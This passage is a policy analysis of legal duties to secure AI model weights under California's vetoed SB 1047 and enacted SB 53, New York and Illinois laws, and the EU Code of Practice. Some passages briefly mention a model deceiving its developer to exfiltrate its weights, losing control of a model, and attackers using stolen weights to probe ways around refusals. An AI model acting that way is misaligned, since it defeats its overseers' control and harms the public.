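In a statement summarised in the same article, AI researchers at seven University of California campuses and two other universities said they feared that companies would publish fewer models, and called the assessment of AI risks and capabilities unscientific. Even after the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats told the Assembly's Speaker that the bill would push developers towards closed models. Shortly before the veto, the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, repeated that the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development.

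| Critic | Date (2024) | Target of the objection | What the amendments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, first letter | After the Senate vote in May | Liability for a model's "hazardous capability" | Removed the term in June; some responsibility for misuse remained |
| Meta | June | Liability for others' use; tests for which no standards existed | Softened the liability standard in August; kept the tests |
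| Ng, second letter | Between the June and August amendments | Security; certification; regulator | Had already limited security to copies the developer controls; removed perjury and the Division in August |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Liability; shutdown; certification; regulator; security as a cost | Closed the shutdown gap and removed perjury and the Division in August |
| Li | 6 August | Liability; shutdown | Had largely exempted downloaded copies from shutdown in June |
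| Lofgren | 7 August | Liability; shutdown | The same |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | 8 August | Derivatives and liability; certification; regulator's thresholds | Replaced "reasonable assurance" and removed perjury in August; kept responsibility for derivatives |
| University of California researchers | Early August | Fewer open releases; unscientific risk assessment | Left the duty to assess risk |
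| CalChamber | 9 August | Safety determination; liability; shutdown; regulator | Had removed the determination in June |
| Brooks | 23 August | Security; shutdown in earlier drafts; tracing | None followed on these points; he overlooked the limits already in the text |
| House Science Committee Democrats | After 15 August | Incentive to keep models closed | None answered it |
| AI Alliance | Before the veto | General burden on open source | None followed |

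Liability for other people's use comes up most often in the table, and it is also the objection that the amendments answered least completely.

### The case for the bill

Wiener first argued that the bill's $100 million threshold would exempt nearly everyone. In his May letter, he promised that "teenagers tinkering with open model weights at home" would have no duties under the bill. He also listed harsher measures he had rejected, including a state licence for releasing frontier models, automatic liability for damage, and lawsuits by members of the public.

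Opponents answered that the threshold would not stay high for long. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute conceded that the bill would ban no existing open model, but called the bill a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. Andreessen Horowitz said training computation was growing 4.1 times a year. It also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, not for training a model from scratch. The firm also wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, when small modifications did not make a person a developer.

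The deeper disagreement was over whether stopping a release would do any harm. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Zvi told Understanding AI. Wiener was more conciliatory in May, saying that developers would comply if their tests found no extremely hazardous capability and would otherwise need reasonable safeguards before release. He wanted the bill to cover only the risk a model added beyond that of search engines.

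Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported SB 1047. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Kohler reports Bengio's argument that open models can do irreversible harm, and that forbidding illegal use in a licence does not prevent it.

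Understanding AI accepted Zvi's reasoning for existential risks but not for ordinary ones such as cyberattacks. Zvi's argument also assumes the test would identify the right models. If a company holds back a harmless model because its lawyers are nervous, the law has prevented a release that should have gone ahead. Supporters could reply that a mistaken delay is easier to fix than a mistaken publication, since the company can publish later.

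The weight this deserves depends on how soon dangerous models were likely to arrive. Wiener himself wrote in May that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities and that the next generation would probably lack them too. Anthropic, a closed developer that gave the amended bill measured support, thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and wanted lawmakers to deal with disinformation and discrimination first.

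### The federal position in July 2024

Lofgren could point to federal support. On 30 July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published a report on models with widely available weights. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* quotes its advice against "immediately restricting the wide availability of open model weights". According to Lofgren's summary, the agency also wanted the government to monitor open models actively in case risks arose.

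The NTIA advised monitoring the field and holding off on restrictions while evidence was thin, but it left room for restrictions later. SB 1047 would have applied only to later, larger models. It would have made each developer look for danger before publishing, which would have produced some of the evidence needed for monitoring. The NTIA's report therefore supported the critics' view that nobody had yet shown open models to be too dangerous to publish, but it was not an argument against requiring tests.

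### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) had little to do with open source. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it rested on too little empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

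In his veto message, Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought that a California-only law might well be justified. The message does not mention open-source software, published weights or the duty to secure them. Its closest point is a general worry about curtailing innovation.

Newsom's reasoning partly matched the critics' case. Like Ng and Howard, he wanted rules about how people use AI, and like Lofgren, he wanted better evidence. But his objection to the size threshold supported a broader law. Most open models were too small for SB 1047 to cover, and a law that also covered smaller models with dangerous capabilities could have applied to more of them.

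Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his veto message. At a symposium in May he had warned against over-regulating AI. By September he had heard from Pelosi and other members of Congress, and an *Open Letter* with 228 signatories, led by Berkeley academics, had asked him to veto the bill, arguing that it would stifle open-source AI. His message doesn't show whether any of this influenced him.

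The veto also left the critics' forecasts untested, including the forecast that Meta would stop publishing its largest models under the bill. Most of the people who predicted this wanted the bill to fail. Ion Stoica, the Berkeley computer scientist whose name comes first on the veto letter, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open models took the lead even though the bill failed.

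## What do US state laws now require for unreleased weights?

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a description of how they protect "unreleased model weights" and to follow that description. The law sets no minimum level of protection and does not stop anyone from publishing weights. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, both due to take effect in January 2027.

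### What a developer must publish

SB 53 requires a developer to write a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

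The framework must cover ten topics, the seventh of which is cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Transfer includes theft by hackers or employees, and modification includes tampering such as planting hidden behaviour in a model. The clause doesn't mention access or misuse, which SB 1047 had listed, so it doesn't clearly cover an intruder who runs the model on the company's own servers without copying or changing the weights. Most measures that prevent theft would also stop such an intruder.

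The developer decides how strong the protection must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written shortly before the final votes, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. In terms of RAND's five security levels, a company could comply by describing and implementing defenses good enough to stop opportunistic hackers. Another company could break the law by promising defenses against foreign intelligence agencies and falling slightly short, even though its weights were far safer.

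This gives company lawyers a reason to make the promises modest and vague, but other parts of the act discourage this. Developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, so a company that lags behind its rivals may have to reveal that publicly. They must also review the framework every year and, if they materially change it, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken security quietly.

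The public may still learn little about how a company guards its weights, because developers may redact whatever they need to protect their cybersecurity, their trade secrets, public safety or national security. This is reasonable, since a detailed public account of a company's defenses would help attackers. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not require it to send that text to the state.

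### Who must comply

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. Only "large frontier developers" must publish a framework. These are frontier developers whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They do not need a framework, so they have no duty to secure weights. The act would not require a start-up with very low sales to explain how it protects its weights from theft, even if it had raised billions of dollars and trained a model as capable as any on the market.

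SB 53 also doesn't cover most companies that fine-tune other people's models. Their version may count as a frontier model because of the computing used to train the original, but the company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that downloads a published frontier model and spends a few million dollars making a more dangerous private version therefore has no duty under SB 53 to protect it. SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold for fine-tuners, at 3 × 10^25 operations.

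A smaller problem is that the act may not protect models early in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. But the act defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the definitions exclude early checkpoints but include those saved after the run passes that figure, which are worth far more to a thief. SB 1047 would have required protection before training began.

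### Which weights are unreleased?

SB 53 does not define "unreleased", and another provision makes the word harder to interpret. The report that accompanies each new model must give its "release date", even when the company only sells access online. Someone could therefore argue that a model is released, and the security duty ends, on the day customers can use it.

That reading would leave the weights behind the most widely used AI services unprotected, although they are among the weights most worth stealing. It also fits the security clause poorly, because "unreleased" describes the weights and not the model, and customers of an online service never receive the weights. Courts must construe the act liberally in line with its purposes, so they would very probably treat the weights of an online-only model as unreleased.

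The duty to secure a set of weights therefore ends only when the developer publishes that set. A company that retires an old model without publishing it must keep applying its security practices to the weights. Publishing one model does not affect the duty for related models. If Lambert is right about which version Meta published as Muse Spark Open, the original Muse Spark 1.2 is still unreleased, as are any checkpoints and any test version without refusals.

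The word "unreleased" also excludes tampering with published weights, a risk unrelated to secrecy. If an intruder breaks into a developer's website and replaces a published model with a version containing a hidden flaw, everyone who downloads it afterwards gets the corrupted copy. This is unauthorised modification, but the framework need not cover it because the weights have already been released.

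### Publishing a model under SB 53

The act has no rule specific to open-weight releases. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes offering it as a download or as an online service. A large developer that publishes weights must therefore do the same paperwork as one that sells access. By the day of release, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

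No official has to approve the release, and no level of risk makes it unlawful under the act. But a developer can limit itself through its framework, which must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. For example, if the framework says the company will keep the weights private when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, publishing such a model would break the framework and therefore the law. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published its reasons.

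The act does not cover risks from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". An open developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk because other open models provide similar information. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it ruled out fewer models as sources.

### How "unreleased" entered the text

The final security clause of SB 1047 used the phrase "controlled by the developer" instead. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. At the time, SB 53 covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. They built on the experts' "trust, but verify" approach and required the largest companies to make safety disclosures. The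 5 September version contained the phrase "unreleased model weights", so it was probably added in the July rewrite or in the two months after it.

There is little sign that anyone fought over the change from "controlled by the developer" to "unreleased". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had become narrower to meet opponents' concerns, and did not mention weights in any of them. The most likely reason for the change is that a developer cannot guard against the transfer of a file it is giving away, and "unreleased" makes this clearer.

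The thirteen changes concern other matters. The legislature dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In July the bill still would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the final act, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

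The main SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 leaves out are the duty to have reasonable protections, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 53 also leaves out the rules on derivative models made by other people. Open-source developers had objected most to those rules, which would have made them responsible for what strangers did with a published model.

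### Stolen weights and reportable incidents

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of "the model weights of a frontier model", but only if someone dies or is physically injured as a result.

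The injury requirement matters most for private weights. If a criminal gang copies the weights of a company's best model and the company notices the next day, the theft is not yet a reportable incident of that kind, because nobody has been hurt. It becomes one if the gang later uses the model in an attack that injures someone, but by then the authorities have lost their chance to prepare. The committee's list of changes shows that the legislature deliberately narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A theft might still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get its weights out, because that category requires evidence of materially increased risk but no injury.

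The definition also lacks the word "unreleased", so it applies to published weights. For example, a hospital might run a downloaded frontier model on its own servers. If an intruder altered the weights and the model then gave bad advice that injured a patient, the incident would meet the literal definition, because it was an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that resulted in injury. The developer would have to report the incident if it learned of it, even though it had never controlled the hospital's copy.

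Fine-tuning a published model is normally authorised, but many licences forbid certain uses, and the act doesn't settle whether breaking a licence makes a modification "unauthorized". If it does, a developer with strict terms would have more incidents to report than one that allowed everything. A court could avoid this odd result by reading "unauthorized" as a reference to security breaches, which fits better with the words "access" and "exfiltration".

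On either reading, the consequences for open developers are modest. They must report these incidents when they discover them, but the reporting rule does not require them to prevent the incidents, look for them or recall the model. The same applies when a published model contributes to a catastrophe, which is a separate kind of reportable incident. This is much less than SB 1047 would have required, and the reports could give the state some evidence about how people misuse published models.

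### Penalties and whistleblowers

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report incidents, though they are also required to.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a company breaks its promises about weight security, so enforcement will depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose it defines such incidents more widely, to include unauthorised access to weights even when this leads only to property damage, and even when the model is below the computing threshold. Staff who guard the weights against theft should therefore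 qualify. The company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is not following its published practices.

The table sets SB 53's two rules on weights beside the clauses they replaced.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53, security practices | SB 53, incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | All frontier developers |
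| Which weights | The model and derivatives "controlled by the developer" | "Unreleased model weights" | "The model weights of a frontier model" |
| Which threats | Unauthorised access, misuse, unsafe modification | Unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or injury |
| What the developer must do | Keep reasonable protections in place | Publish its practices and follow them | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
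| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, with fines only for large developers |
| When the duty ends | No end date | When the developer publishes the weights | Continues after publication |

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version called for protections for frontier models "within the large developer's control", much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General would be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services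 would oversee developers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its AI Safety Measures Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares state and international rules and finds that nearly all require security measures, such as protecting weights against unauthorised access.

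Laws with the same structure can still cover different weights. For example, Meta has published the weights of Muse Spark Open and presumably keeps a copy on its own servers. A duty limited to "unreleased" weights no longer covers that copy, but a duty limited to models within the developer's control does, so Meta would still have to protect it from tampering. A duty covering all weights would extend to copies on strangers' computers, which Meta cannot protect. A company subject to all three state laws has to check which weights each act covers before assuming that publishing a model ends its duty everywhere.

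### The first year of SB 53

There is still little official evidence on how SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, but only from January 2027.

The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer. It supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them while public bodies check their claims. It calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Two of the study's thirteen writers have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law, one to Anthropic and one to the Office of Emergency Services.

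Much of the study is a guide to decisions California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be. Detail matters greatly for weight security because an auditor can check a promise that two people must approve every copy of the weights, but not a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

The study also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Events in 2026 gave this some urgency. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The hack may have fallen outside the law because losing control of a model, like theft of its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack or a theft can do serious damage without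 hurting anyone.

### What California may do next

Newsom responded to the incidents with an executive order in September 2026. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch". On 18 November, Newsom released the resulting report, which recommended new laws.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a report that recommends baseline state standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design successor systems. None of these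 headline recommendations mentions model weights or their publication.

The proposed baseline standards would probably have the largest effect on weights. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that they would cover security as well as safety. If lawmakers included weight protection, developers would have to meet a state minimum and could no longer comply by following a weak plan of their own. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to keep the word "unreleased". A minimum limited to unreleased weights would leave developers free to publish, but developers could not meet one that also applied to published copies.

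The shutdown power brings back a problem that took the legislature several drafts to solve in SB 1047. Johnson reports that the state would use the power when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. A company that has published its weights could not fully comply, because downloaded copies would keep running. Unless the new law limits shutdown to copies the developer controls, as the final SB 1047 did, critics will be able to call it a ban on open release, with better grounds than before. Independent testing could also restrict publication if the legislature required developers to pass the tests before deployment and kept SB 53's definition of deployment. No developer under the law could then publish weights without passing.

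The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects endorsements that add some details. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, welcomes a recommendation to classify companies that spend heavily on research and development as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue. This would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI praises the report but notes that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent testers. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, says he will move quickly to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

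## When does the EU duty to secure weights end?

In the European Union, a developer's duty to protect a model's weights ends when anyone can download them or when the developer securely deletes them. It also ends if someone else, anywhere in the world, publishes a more capable model. These rules come from a voluntary Code of Practice, not from the EU's AI Act itself. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Other parts of the Code can stop a developer from publishing weights.

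### The Act and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The largest Llama 3.1 model was below California's threshold but is well above the EU's.

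CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers under Article 55: test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The security must be "adequate", a term the article does not define. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft as dangers to consider, and securing the weights as one way to deal with them. Article 55 sets no date or event that ends the duty.

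The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it over nine months. The Code's own objectives say that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). CSET therefore slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. The Act reserves that formal presumption for European technical standards. Signing still helps, because a developer that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

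### Why the open-source exemption does not help

Article 53(2) of the Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption expressly excludes models with systemic risk, and it does not cover the security duty, which is in a different article.

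Recital 104 explains the exclusion on the ground that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model from the rules if it presents a systemic risk. Publishing a model partly substitutes for documentation, since outsiders can examine it, but does not stop anyone from using the model in an attack. Recital 112 adds that compliance may be harder to achieve after an open release, so the authorities particularly need early notice of models that developers plan to publish.

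Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open would probably fail the test anyway because of its restrictions. But even under the most permissive licence, the developer of a model that presents systemic risk must comply with Article 55, so it must secure the weights until it publishes them.

### What signatories promise

The security duty is Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk. Signatories promise adequate protection throughout a model's life, including its development, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Covering development avoids the gap in SB 53's definitions for early training. Developers may add protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

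Each signatory must write down a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. This is close to the third of RAND's five security levels. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had named that level as a minimum. The final commitment does not name a RAND level, but developers must still report how far their security matches recognised guidance such as RAND's. The final text has no fixed requirement to stop foreign intelligence services, which are covered only as "other expected threat actors", although a company with one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect them.

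An appendix lists the protections. Developers must keep a register of every device that stores weights, encrypt the files, receive alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and limit the number of people with direct access. They must also run background checks on staff who could reach the weights. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. SB 53, by contrast, lets each company choose both the objective and the measures.

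The rule on reporting stolen weights is also stricter than California's. Signatories must report a serious breach in which weights were copied out, even if nobody was injured. They must send a first report to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, within five days of learning about the breach.

### Publishing or deleting the weights

Signatories must keep protecting a model's parameters (its weights) until they are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The chapter doesn't explain this end point, but it makes sense. As RAND noted, there is no point in securing copies of a published model, and a securely deleted model can no longer be stolen. Deletion has to be secure because a forgotten backup would still contain the complete model.

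The EU wording makes clear when the duty ends, which is open to interpretation under SB 53. The duty continues for a model that is on the market only through an online service, because nobody can download its weights. It also continues for a retired model that the company keeps in storage.

A developer often has several versions of a model, and in the chapter's glossary "model" means whichever version the context requires. The sensible reading is that publication ends the duty only for the version people can download. The appendix supports this reading, since most of its specific protections cover "unreleased model parameters".

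If Meta followed the Code, it would not have to keep protecting the published version of Muse Spark, but it would still have to protect Muse Spark 1.3 if that version is more capable. It would also have to protect a private version without refusals, because nobody can download it and it is at least as capable as the published one. The practical gain from protecting this private version would be modest, since anyone with the published weights can try to train the refusals away. An early checkpoint would need no protection under the Code, because it is less capable than a model Meta has already published.

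### When a competitor publishes something better

That last result follows from Commitment 6, which exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights are publicly available for download. A thief has little to gain from stealing a weaker model when a stronger one can be downloaded, so the theft adds hardly any risk.

The third draft did not include this exemption in its security commitment, but it did set out principles that point towards one, including that a measure should be necessary and should not impose an excessive burden. The Act's definition of systemic risk also helps to explain the exemption, because it covers only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter, but they warned that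 hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that they had suggested raising the threshold to 10^26. Without the exemption, many companies would have to pay for strong security around models that few criminals would want to steal.

If a company in Paris starts selling online access to a new model in January, when no open-weight model is as good, it must protect the model's weights in full. If a laboratory in China then publishes the weights of a model in April that beats the Paris model on every relevant test, Commitment 6 stops applying to the Paris model that day, even though the company has published nothing. The company needs no permission and has no notice period to observe. The Chinese laboratory need not have signed the Code or have customers in Europe, as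 long as people can download its model's weights.

In June the Paris company finishes a better model, which the Chinese one does not match. The new model needs full protection, and if it is stored on the same servers as the old one, the company will probably keep protecting both. The company also loses the exemption for its January model if it trains that model further until it overtakes the Chinese one.

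*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report proposing a tiered approach to open-weight release, finds that open models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, which is consistent with the measurements cited earlier. At that pace, even a leading closed model might need protection under Commitment 6 for only part of a year. A company whose best model trails the open leaders never has the duty. A half-trained model may also be worse than one already online, in which case the duty does not yet cover it. Read literally, the Code requires a developer to start securing a new model only once it has overtaken the best open one, despite the promise to protect models throughout their lives.

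### What does "inferior" mean?

The glossary does not define "inferior", and models rarely rank in the same order on every task. Suppose the Chinese model is better at coding but worse at biology than the Paris model. Which one is inferior then depends on how the two are compared.

| Reading of "inferior" | Is the Paris model exempt? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Worse on at least one test | Yes | Nearly every model loses to an open one at something |
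| Worse on average | Perhaps, depending on how much coding counts | A good average can hide a dangerous strength |
| Worse at everything | No | The exemption would almost never apply |
| Worse in general ability and in every area tied to a systemic risk | No | The company needs good tests of dangerous abilities |

In Amazon's figures, cited earlier, the open Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one public coding test, but no open model came close to Fable 5.2 on Amazon's private tasks. If losing one test were enough to end the duty, the Code would allow Anthropic to stop securing Fable 5.2's weights, which the drafters cannot have intended.

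The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different commitment, sets out the usual method for interpreting the Code. The reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and the provision's purpose. The reader also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

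The ordinary meaning of "inferior" does not settle how to compare two models, but an appendix in the same text, on "similarly safe or safer" models, offers a possible method. It reduces a developer's other duties if the developer's model scores no higher than a suitable reference model on tests of general ability and of the abilities relevant to a particular risk. Negligible differences do not count, and the developer must allow for uncertainty. The FAR.AI talk gives the example of a company that shows its largest model is safe and then has much less to do for two smaller ones.

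Commitment 6 does not refer to this test. But the Code requires signatories to interpret every commitment in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, and the stated purpose of Commitment 6 is to keep the risk from theft acceptable. If the Paris model gives much better help with a biological weapon than anything online, a terrorist would gain a great deal by stealing it, whatever the Chinese model can do with code. The last row of the table is therefore the best reading, and the Paris company must keep guarding its model. One could argue against this reading that the drafters left the test out on purpose because they wanted something simpler.

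The exemption requires "at least one" better open model, and the glossary limits such comparisons to a single version of each model, so the company cannot combine one open model that is better at coding with another that is better at biology. It also cannot rely on a small specialised biology tool, because "model" in this chapter means a general-purpose model with systemic risk. An equally capable open model is not enough either, because the company's own model must be inferior.

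Developers should also compare what the models can do with their refusals removed, because a thief can remove refusals from stolen weights just as a user can from downloaded ones. A closed model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be more capable in biology than an open model that answers them incorrectly.

The choice of tests also affects the date. Open models lag further behind in cyber capabilities than in general ability, so a developer that relied on a general index could drop its protections before an open model matched its own at hacking. On Raschka's and Barry's figures, it would be three or four months early. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, restates the exemption in an example of a company framework but does not explain "inferior" either. A signatory would be fairly safe using the appendix's test, but relying on an average score would create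 a legal risk and possibly a physical one.

### What the exemption gives up

An intruder in a company's systems could tamper with a model that millions of people use, as well as copy it. A stronger open model does not reduce the danger of tampering, yet the exemption removes all of Commitment 6, including the appendix's measures against sabotage. A narrower exemption could have removed only the protections against copying.

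Stolen weights can also help an attacker bypass the safeguards on the company's own service. With a private copy, the attacker can try thousands of ways around the model's refusals without the company noticing, then use the successful ones against the live product. The risk is smaller when the company has other filters, but it remains even if a better model is available elsewhere.

The rule also lets one careless developer end the duty for every developer with a less dangerous model. Even if the Paris company judged its model too dangerous to publish, the Code stops requiring it to protect that model from theft once a competitor publishes a more dangerous one. Most of the harm comes from the competitor's release, but the comparison between the two models could be wrong, and nobody can reverse a theft that results from the mistake.

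These losses are probably small at the leading companies, which protect their weights for commercial reasons and have newer models to guard on the same systems. Article 55 also still applies and has no exemption for inferior models. The Commission could argue that a developer with no defenses against tampering does not have an "adequate" level of security, even if Commitment 6 no longer applies. The developer would reply that it had followed a Code written to show what "adequate" means, and it would have a strong case.

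### How the Code can prevent publication

Measure 4.2, not Commitment 6, limits a developer's freedom to publish. It allows a signatory to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to judge the risks correctly before publishing.

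Under Measure 5.1, that answer depends on how people will get the model. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and suit the developer's "release and distribution strategy". One listed example is staged access, which can include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Staged access is optional, and the word "initially" suggests that the drafters expected some developers to publish later.

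Suppose a model refuses to help with nerve agents but gives expert instructions after a few hours of fine-tuning. A company could perhaps sell online access to it, with filters on questions and answers and no fine-tuning by customers, but could not reasonably call the same safeguards adequate for publication. To publish the model, the company would have to make the dangerous ability much harder to recover, perhaps by filtering the training data, which is another of the Code's examples. SB 1047 would have had much the same effect by forbidding releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

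The main difference is who decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under SB 1047, a court would have judged whether it was unreasonable. Signatories to the Code set their own criteria, based on measurable levels of capability, and must justify those criteria. They must also leave a safety margin in case somebody disables the safeguards. No official has to approve the release, but the AI Office receives the developer's framework and a report on each model.

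CSET sees the advance criteria as critical because they stop developers from relaxing their standards when a release is due. The criteria make this harder but don't rule it out, since a developer can still revise its framework if it records the change and the reasons for it and sends the new version to the AI Office.

### Who has signed

CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta had announced that it would not sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in early August 2025, included those four as well as Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

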